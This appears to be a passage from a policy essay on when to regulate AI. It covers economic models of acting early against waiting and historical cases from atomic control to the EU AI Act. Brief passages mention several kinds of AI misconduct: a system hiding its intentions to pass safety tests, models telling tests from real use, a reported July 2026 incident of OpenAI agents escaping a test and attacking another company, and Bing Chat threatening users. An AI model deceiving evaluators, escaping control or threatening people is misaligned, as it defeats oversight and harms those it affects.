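The same reasoning can favour acting early. Suppose a safeguard costs 3 and would prevent a loss of 100, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. If society waits, it learns whether the danger is real and can skip the safeguard if it is not. However, with probability *q*, the safeguard will no longer work by then.

Acting now costs 3 whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if there is no danger. If the danger is real, waiting costs 3 when the window is still open and 100 when it has closed. The average cost of waiting is therefore 0.1 × [3(1 − *q*) + 100*q*], or 0.3 + 9.7*q*. This is more than 3 when *q* is above 28 per cent. For a safeguard that costs *c* and prevents a loss *L* that has probability *p*, acting now is better when

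q > c(1 − p) / (p(L − c))

Nine times out of ten, a society that follows this rule will find that it didn't need the safeguard, but buying it was still the right decision. A cheaper safeguard is easier to justify, and at a cost of 1 the threshold falls to 9 per cent. At the original cost, the threshold rises to 59 per cent if the danger has a 5 per cent chance of being real, and to 57 per cent if the danger is as likely as before but the safeguard works only half the time. If the danger has less than a 3 per cent chance of being real, the safeguard is never worth buying in advance at that cost.

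Much of the dispute about the speed of AI progress is in effect about *q*, which is higher if an intelligence explosion is likely.

### Rules can also be hard to undo

Regulation can be as hard to undo as deployment, so the advice to keep options open doesn't settle whether to act early. Companies build their business around a rule, officials' jobs depend on it, and repealing a rule that delayed a medicine can't help people who have already died.

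Climate economists faced this problem earlier. Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions more before the science is settled. He also pointed out that money spent on equipment to reduce emissions can't be recovered, which is a reason to cut them less. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph showed in 1997 that the prospect of better information doesn't always justify lower emissions now. Irreversibility affects today's choice only if people may later want to do something it prevents.

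The safeguard example shows how much it matters whether a rule can be reversed. Suppose the safeguard is a law that costs 9 in total because nobody can repeal it for years. Acting now is then better only if *q* is above 89 per cent. Now suppose that the law expires after one period unless legislators renew it, and that by then they know whether the danger is real. The law costs 3 if the danger is imaginary and 9 if it is real, and the threshold falls to 30 per cent. An expiry date restores nearly all of the case for acting early, provided that legislators let an unnecessary law expire.

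### How quickly should an economy adopt AI?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies the irreversibility effect to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may be harmful. If it is harmful, a disaster such as mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks eventually reveals this, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there will never be one.

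If both technologies suit a sector equally well, a planner who cares about the average result should switch it when

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain, where N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology. On the right, μ is the probability that the new technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then strike, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck. The bracket is the total cost of being stuck. It depends on the growth rates of the two technologies, g_N and g_O, the discount rate ρ, and the damage δ, measured as a multiple of the sector's output.

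The best policy is to start adopting AI in the least dangerous sectors and speed up as confidence grows. To illustrate this, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance that AI is harmful, an average of 20 years until the disaster if it is, and damages of one to five times output. They also assume that half of the sectors would be unable to switch back. If AI raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years.

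If AI raises growth to 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. When output grows nearly as fast as people discount the future, most of the benefits also lie far ahead, so a short delay loses little of them. Faster growth delays adoption most in dangerous sectors. On the same figures, the formula implies that the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one, but that the last sectors should adopt the faster one much later.

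Left alone, companies would adopt AI too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but a government would need to know the likely damage in each. A single tax can't fix the order of adoption if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors adopt AI freely and keeps it out of high-risk ones until a set date.

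These results hold only if growth stays below the discount rate, which is 4 per cent a year here, so the model can't describe an intelligence explosion. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

### What if people learn only by using it?

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that last assumption. In its model, people learn about harm only if they use AI, and they learn sooner the more they use it, so they learn nothing during a pause.

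Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 40 in each. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent. If people can learn from use and withdraw AI afterwards, full adoption is worthwhile in Gans's set-up up to about 39 per cent. Between 25 and 39 per cent, a planner should adopt AI despite an expected loss in the first period, because the value of what is learned for the second period outweighs that loss.

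If adoption is irreversible, the planner should adopt AI fully only when the risk of harm is below about 15 per cent. At 20 per cent, the planner should start with about 69 per cent of possible uses. At 27 per cent, AI wouldn't be worth adopting without the chance to learn, but with it the planner should still start with about 45 per cent of uses. Above roughly 29 per cent, the planner should not adopt AI. The chance to learn therefore leads an optimistic planner to adopt less at first and a moderately pessimistic one to adopt more.

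The harm determines which kind of learning is realistic. Drug regulators learn much from trials before a medicine goes on sale, and laboratory tests can show whether a model helps people make a weapon. But they can't show how chatbots will change the study habits of millions of pupils. Gans argues that wide use would reveal such harms sooner, so governments could respond. He also finds that preparing to limit the damage can replace some of this learning, because a society that can cope well with a harm has less need to find out early whether the harm is real.

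Gans's argument works well for harms that are visible, limited and repairable. It is much weaker for a loss of control, because people might not get a later chance to use what they learned. Gans leaves out concentration of power, and doubts that learning from use could guide policy on it. A group that gained power through AI could prevent the correction that his model relies on.

### Speed limits

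A regulator usually knows less about a new AI system than the company that builds it. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for rules that work acceptably even if the regulator has no idea what the company will learn. They are especially worried about "weak optimism", in which each test that passes without a disaster may leave the company just confident enough to continue, although a regulator with the same information would stop. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and does damage of 100 if it isn't, but the company would bear only 20 of that damage. The company will continue if it puts the probability of harm below 33 per cent, while society should continue only if the probability is below 9 per cent.

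A tax that rises steadily with the scale of research doesn't prevent this, and the worst-case harm to society is unlimited. A fixed fee and a hard cap on the project's scale give the best guarantee. The company pays nothing beyond the fee while it is below the cap, so it stops if it discovers something alarming, and it has to stop at the cap however confident it feels.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends this to people who learn both by using a technology and by waiting. The technology is irreversible, so its scale can only go up. The best rule is now an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale at each date and moves the cap as the regulator learns more. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it ran the company with only its own information.

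This works because the company's gains from success, relative to its losses from failure, are at least as large as society's. If even such a company chooses to go slower than the limit, it probably knows something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees society a better worst-case outcome. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is also the only such rule that the regulator will never later have reason to abandon. This is useful because governments can't easily bind their successors.

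The guarantee covers what the company knows and wants, but it doesn't protect society from a bad estimate by the regulator, who still has to judge how likely the technology is to be harmful and how quickly the evidence will arrive. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, because people have since learned a lot from continued scaling without significant harm.

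### Growth against extinction

All of these models treat harm as something people can compare with lost output. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for higher living standards. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. People should continue until

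v = g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is now the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. The ratio on the right is 10. Since v rises as people get richer, they should use AI until v reaches 10 and then stop.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, people should use AI for 40 years. They would then face a one in three chance of extinction, and would be 55 times richer if they survived. If extra consumption loses value faster, so that welfare has an upper limit, the best period of use can be 4.5 years, which would make people 57 per cent richer with a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead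 of 1, the ratio is only 5, and people should not use AI at all under either assumption about welfare.

Jones made up the 1 and 2 per cent figures to illustrate the trade-off. He cautions that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations, according to Stanford GSB Insights' *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024). The simple model also treats the risk as known and fixed, so it leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added the possibility of a pause. After a correction to the computer code in August 2025, the results showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases where the original results had not.

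Jones finds one important exception to his cautious results. If AI also helps people live longer, they may rationally accept a large risk to their lives, because they could gain longer lives as well as more consumption.

### Delay while people are dying

Bostrom (2026) bases his whole case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on that exception. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone alive will otherwise die of ageing or other causes. He counts only people alive now, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds. On these assumptions, launching immediately raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

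The 97 per cent figure is for a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research reduces the risk over time, a delay may be better than either. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best delay for these lifespans is then about nine years. If research removes nine tenths a year, the best delay is less than two years. If it removes only a hundredth, the best choice is to launch at once, because the risk of dying while waiting would outweigh the gain in safety.

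Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after the first AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to build AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with a 50 per cent risk would pass three in a row only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a system with a 20 per cent risk and 73 per cent for one with a 10 per cent risk. Such tests are therefore much better at finding very dangerous systems than at distinguishing between fairly safe ones. The best launch date then depends on the results, and is sooner after good ones and later after bad ones. But Bostrom's earlier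 argument in *Superintelligence* casts doubt on relying on the results this way, because a system that hid its intentions could pass the tests and still be dangerous.

In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he sees in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expects people to quote its calculation as support for acceleration, although it assumes away almost all of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom says the calculation doesn't imply any policy by itself. He also admits that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it.

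The answer depends most on whose interests count. Suppose humanity could last another million years and we value every year equally. A ten-year delay then loses only 0.001 per cent of the future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 100,000. Bostrom set this view aside for later work. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warns that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger ones. The elderly and the sick have more to gain from speed than the young, who can wait.

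### Rival states

In all of these models, one decision-maker controls the pace. Koh and Sanguanmoo model one regulator and one company, and Acemoglu and Lensman model one planner for the whole economy. Bostrom lists secret foreign programmes and cheating on agreements among the ways a pause could fail, but leaves them out of his calculations. Gans notes that countries can learn from each other's mistakes, which tempts each to let others go first.

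A rival can remove most of the value of waiting. In the first example, suppose that a rival deploys the technology with probability *r* even if the country waits, and that a harmful technology hurts everyone. Waiting is then worth 9 − 10*r*, compared with 8 for deploying now, so it is better only if the rival is less than 10 per cent likely to deploy.

Each country can expect 9 if both wait and gets 8 if both deploy, and in either case neither gains by switching alone. An agreement to wait could therefore hold in this example if each country could check what the other was doing. It would be harder to keep if deploying first also gave one country power over the other, as it might in a race between hostile states.

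Rivals change the safeguard example less. A country that invests in defences against cyberattacks benefits from them whatever its rivals do, and rivals who might rush ahead make it more likely that the opportunity to act will end early.

### Small probabilities and very large losses

The examples so far have a single possible loss of known size. Real losses vary, and the average can depend heavily on the worst ones. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than *x* is 1/*x*, so a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely. Losses between 10 and 100 then add 2.3 to the average, as do losses between 100 and 1,000 and in every tenfold range above that, so the average is infinite. If the chance is 1/*x*² instead, each tenfold range adds only a tenth as much as the one before, and the average is 2.

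A distribution in which extreme losses stay this likely has a "fat tail". The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate change might have one, and that the worst outcomes could then dominate any cost-benefit analysis. William Nordhaus replied that this holds only under special assumptions about how bad the worst outcomes are. With AI, the loss of everyone now alive would be enormous but finite, so the average loss is also finite unless we place unlimited value on future generations. The benefits of AI may also have a fat tail, and so may the harm from regulation, for example if a government used a system for enforcing a pause to keep itself in power permanently.

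Critics compare the case for acting early to Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to live as a believer. In a modern version called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. If an argument for regulating AI works the same way, it could justify almost any measure against almost any imagined disaster.

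One reply is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a limit of 1 in 10,000. But a society that applied this limit to a thousand separate dangers, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000, would ignore a nearly 5 per cent chance that at least one of them occurs. Another reply is to cap how much any outcome can count, as Jones does in his more cautious cases.

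The comparison is unfair to people who think the risk is substantial. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey of AI experts whose median estimate of existential risk was about 10 per cent. Such estimates are judgements rather than measured frequencies, but ordinary safety policy deals with much smaller risks. The American nuclear regulator aims for less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

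The charge has more force against particular measures. A 10 per cent risk of disaster doesn't justify a measure that has only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it. Its supporters would be relying on the size of the stakes, and an equally small chance of the measure causing a disaster would cancel the benefit. Supporters of a measure need to explain how it would work and how often it might fail.

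Experts also disagree widely about the risk itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a forecasting study in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100. If those estimates were 0.1 and 10 per cent, and the window was certain to close, a safeguard against a loss of 100 would be worth up to 0.1 on the lower estimate and up to 10 on the higher one.

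## What happened when governments and scientists acted early, and when they waited?

Formulas for the best time to act need probabilities, and people who face a new technology rarely have them. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described their position as a dilemma. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful effects to justify the change. By the time the effects are clear, control has become "costly and slow". In his example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. The pollution is now obvious, but so much else depends on the car that changing it is hard.

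Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that he instead advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo at little expense. Genus and Stirling add in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he wanted societies to keep several technologies available and to prefer many small units to a few large ones. He criticised nuclear power and the space shuttle because such projects take years to build and tie up a lot of money before anyone can tell whether they were a mistake.

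Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast. Collingridge thought reliable early forecasts were impossible, but Croy thinks we are rarely so ignorant. In 1990, for example, engineers could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of cars in general. He recommends developing several versions of a technology and making sure some are easy to correct.

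Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the dilemma is also less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. A new engine may emit the same pollutants as an old one, so regulators can understand the risk before they understand the engine. Strong control is also possible with limited knowledge. Nobody could list every way a nuclear reactor might fail, but there were few reactors, and their operators could add several layers of protection.

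People sometimes wait even when they know of a danger in time to act. In 1925, the physician Alice Hamilton and others warned American officials that lead in petrol would poison the public. Sales continued, and for decades the leading authority on the subject was Robert Kehoe, whose research the industry paid for. Genus and Stirling note that his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The United States began to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s, but that couldn't undo the damage to people who had grown up breathing it.

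### International control of the atom

In 1946 the United States offered to hand its atomic bombs to an international body. Its officials knew what one bomb could do to a city, and two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group of experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, for a plan. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) presented the resulting plan as "a place to begin".

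They didn't believe inspections alone would work, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread these plants across several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed. The United States would give up its bombs in stages.

Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, made the plan tougher before presenting it to the United Nations. Under his version, violators would face certain punishment, which no country could veto, and the process would start with a survey of Soviet uranium (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its research, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States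 revealed anything. The Soviet counterproposal was just as one-sided, since it would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before discussing enforcement.

Neither side changed its position in the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which defeated it. Both sides gave up little by trying, because they continued their bomb programmes throughout. If the plan had been adopted, it would soon have needed revision, because the original report relied on "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could turn into a weapon, and no such fuel exists.

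Some researchers blame the plan's terms for its failure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the lesson that a country won't accept a proposal that locks in a rival's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe think better terms wouldn't have been enough. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and American leaders wanted theirs to deter the Soviet army in Europe. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet military secrets. Their explanation is more convincing because any one of these obstacles could have blocked a fairer plan.

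### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission considered developing a hydrogen bomb. It expected such a weapon to destroy 100 square miles or more, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed the project that October. They thought the danger to humanity far outweighed any military benefit. It was also unclear whether the bomb would work, and the effort would take resources from ordinary atomic bombs, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, also wanted to invite other countries to renounce the weapon. They expected that the United States could detect a violator's tests from a distance.

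Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. The United States set off its first large hydrogen explosion in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller device in August 1953 and a bomb of the more powerful type in November 1955.

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later judged that the committee had been basically right. In the worst plausible case he describes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the Americans would have done nothing until the Soviet test of August 1953, then taken as long to develop the bomb as they really did. They would have tested it in April 1956, five months after the Soviet Union, and would have had a large stock of atomic bombs in the meantime. Restraint would therefore have been easier to reverse than the decision to build.

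Critics answer that an American pause would not have stopped the Soviet bomb. Arms Control Wonk (2011) argues that Truman had good reason to doubt Stalin's restraint, and an essay in The New York Review of Books finds no evidence of Soviet hesitation. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Moscow would have taken a pause for a trick or a sign of weakness. The critics are probably right, but York's calculation already assumes that the Soviet Union goes ahead. It depends more on whether American leaders could have accepted being behind for a few months.

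### Missiles with several warheads

In the late 1960s both superpowers were working on missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Analysts already understood why this was dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one. If each missile carries one warhead, destroying the other side's missiles takes 2,000 missiles, more than either side has. If each carries ten, it takes 200, so whoever fires first could disarm the other and still have 800 missiles left.

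The United States began flight-testing missiles with multiple warheads, each able to hit a separate target, in 1968. It deployed the first of them in 1970, two months after the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge a mutual freeze on new strategic weapons. At the arms talks that year, the United States proposed a ban that required inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union proposed one that allowed testing to continue, which would have let it catch up. Each rejected the other's terms. The agreement they signed in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads per missile.

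Satellites could count launchers but not the warheads inside a missile. Satellites and other sensors could observe flight tests, though, so a test ban could have been verified until the tests succeeded, a window of perhaps two years.

The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973. Its missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so the Americans soon worried about the safety of their own silos. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. Defenders of the decision say that extra warheads were a cheap way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and may have helped persuade Moscow to limit those defences in 1972. The United States and Russia agreed in 1993 to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles, but that treaty never took effect.

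### A ban on blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, several armies had developed lasers that could permanently blind a soldier from far away, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned for a ban before the weapons became common. In October 1995, governments agreed on a treaty that forbids the use or transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States, which had resisted a ban, cancelled its main blinding-laser project.

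More than 100 countries have joined the treaty banning blinding laser weapons, and there has been no confirmed large-scale use. Supporters see this as proof that states can outlaw a weapon before it spreads. Sceptics point out that states gave up little. The treaty has no inspections, does not forbid production, and leaves armies free to use lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle people. States also had little reason to cheat, because a soldier blinded by a laser is no easier to defeat than one wounded by a bullet.

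### Gene splicing and the ozone layer

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine genes from different species. Some planned to put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and they couldn't rule out that it would escape and cause cancer. In July 1974, leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety measures matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health turned these measures into rules for the research it funded, which called for precautions such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

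The pause lasted about seven months, though some work on tumour viruses stayed on hold for several years. As experiments continued without harm, the institutes relaxed the rules from 1978 and exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none. A statute would probably have taken longer to change than an agency's guidelines.

James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, came to regard it as a mistake that frightened the public about a harmless technique. Supporters of the pause answer that nobody knew in 1974 that the technique was harmless. Parson counts the case as a success but admits that one can also read it as a lucky gamble, because the experts had no solid basis for judging the risk. The rules also didn't stop the Soviet Union from secretly using the same methods to develop biological weapons.

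The Montreal Protocol came much later in the life of its technology. Governments signed it in September 1987, more than fifty years after companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1930s. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments still acted early relative to the evidence. When they signed the protocol, researchers still disagreed about what caused the Antarctic loss, and the strongest evidence against CFCs came out within weeks of the signing.

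The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. But it also provided for regular scientific reviews and let members tighten the limits for everyone by a two-thirds vote, without a new treaty. Members voted in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. Poorer countries got more time, as well as money to help them switch. Many of the substitutes warm the climate, so an amendment in 2016 began to phase those down too.

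Those who favour early action see the Montreal Protocol as their best example, since governments started with a modest rule and adjusted it as they learned. Others reply that the problem was unusually easy, because a few large companies made most of the CFCs and could profit from the replacements. But those replacements existed partly because of regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when it expected no further limits on CFCs, and started again in 1986. Compliance was also easy to check. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists detected the rise in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

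### The EU AI Act

The European Union has tried to act early on AI itself. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law that sorted AI systems by their intended use. The law would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that choose job applicants or decide who gets credit, would have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Commission estimated that meeting these requirements would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical system worth €170,000, plus several thousand more for checks.

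ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the EU's AI Act. The draft set rules according to a system's intended use, which didn't suit general-purpose models because the same model can write a poem or screen a job application. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for such models. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn because they feared binding rules would hurt European developers. The compromise of December 2023 requires all providers of general-purpose models to publish some information about them. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold the Commission can change without a new law.

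The act took effect in stages from August 2024. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from that August. The high-risk duties, the core of the original proposal, were due in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Without another delay, the first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

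Critics see Collingridge's dilemma here, because the drafters wrote detailed categories just before the technology outgrew them. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) argues that frameworks like the act either are obscure or presume that "we can define and contain risk in advance". Much of what AI does is an old activity done faster, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes, so existing laws on hiring or lending may already cover it. Parson had earlier listed AI among the technologies whose names cover too many different things, so a law on AI can easily be too broad in one place and too narrow in another.

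Supporters can reply that the EU did correct its mistake. It had rules for general-purpose models in force less than three years after ChatGPT's release, partly because it was already discussing a draft law. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) stresses that Collingridge never thought his dilemma was insurmountable and favoured rules that adapt to new evidence. Civil rights groups complain instead that companies persuaded legislators to delay protections before anyone had tried them. The act has proved easy to revise, but it's too early to say whether it reduces harm, because its main duties don't apply yet.

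### What made early action work?

The cases differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| Case | How others could check | Who had to cooperate | Substitute | How to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Intrusive inspections | Two rival powers | None | In stages, on disputed terms |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Detecting tests from afar | Two rival powers | Atomic bombs | Restart the programme |
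| Multiple warheads, 1970 | Watching flight tests | Two rival powers | Single warheads | New arms talks |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No formal checks | Many states | Other weapons and lasers | Treaty conferences |
| Gene splicing, 1975 | Funders and laboratory committees | Researchers and funders | Safer bacteria | New guidelines |
| CFCs, 1987 | Trade records and air samples | A few producers, then all states | Other chemicals | A vote of members |
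| EU AI Act | Documents and audits | EU institutions and companies | Varies by use | Amendments, some by the Commission |

Verification helped with CFCs, but the laser ban has lasted without it, and two of the nuclear measures failed although outsiders could have checked the tests. The nuclear cases also needed only two governments to agree, so having few actors isn't enough. The clearest similarity among the successes is that people could get most of what they wanted in another way. The biologists could continue their research in safer laboratories, and a company could still sell refrigerators. But neither superpower thought it had a safe substitute for a weapon its rival might build.

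Governments and scientists probably found it easier to act early when they could revise the rules later. Governments could sign a weak ozone treaty because they could strengthen it later, and biologists could accept strict rules because they expected to relax them. But holding back on the hydrogen bomb would also have been easy to reverse, and Truman still rejected it. The option to revise seems to help when the parties mainly disagree about the evidence, but much less when each fears what the other will do.

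These conclusions are weak because there are only seven cases and at least four possible causes, so several explanations fit equally well. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the well-documented negotiations of 1946 are a single observation, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. The measures may also have contributed little to the successes, since the gene experiments might have been safe anyway and armies might never have wanted blinding lasers. As with the technology races, the famous cases are not a fair sample, because warnings that proved false get less attention and nobody can list the useful inventions that an early rule prevented.

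## Should AI policy wait for clearer evidence?

Early warnings about a new technology can prove right, as they did with CFCs, or wrong, as they did with gene splicing, and nobody can tell which at the time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but researchers need time to find out how they affect society, so policymakers risk either entrenching poor measures or acting too late.

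More than 100 experts contributed, including Tom Davidson, who thinks AI might let one country outgrow the rest of the world, and Sayash Kapoor, who expects slow change. They recommend no particular policies. They describe the evidence as now solid for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity, but researchers still rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory to assess dangers from future capabilities. More testing may not close this gap, because AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

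In a February 2026 report covering evidence up to the end of November 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. People regained control, so the incident doesn't refute that judgement. But a policymaker who relied on the report that month was using evidence more than seven months old.

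### Preparing before the evidence arrives

MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue for preparing now. They begin with the objection that we should work only on making superintelligent AI safe, because no other preparation will matter if it takes over, and if it turns out safe, it can solve the remaining problems for us. They accept this reasoning in some cases. For example, if AI will soon be much better at discovering drugs, people gain little by expanding their own search for drugs today.

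A group of people could, for example, seize power before this help arrives, and they would then control the more powerful AI that could otherwise have restored the balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because it is easier for AI to help people who already hold some power than to take over alone. They also suggest deliberately postponing some problems. For example, a treaty against sending probes to settle other star systems would leave time to work out, with AI's help, how to divide those systems.

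Some preparations have to be made before an emergency because institutions work slowly. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to give 15 days' notice. A government can shorten such a notice period in advance, at little expense and without proof that an emergency is coming.

This argument is convincing for preparations that would be useful in many possible futures, but weaker for detailed rules about systems nobody has built. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht thinks specific policies for superintelligence are premature because the effects of superintelligence depend on technical details we don't know. He also expects politicians to take such policies seriously only once human-level AI is in wide use. Until then, he would help governments understand AI and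 cope with job losses, so that they can still make good decisions when it matters. But he assumes some years will pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, and says his argument doesn't suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. His dispute with MacAskill is therefore mostly about how long that gap will be.

### When a demand for proof becomes a reason for delay

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. He wanted rules to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, had objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

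*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that setting the standard of evidence too high can make evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. Past success can also mislead, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

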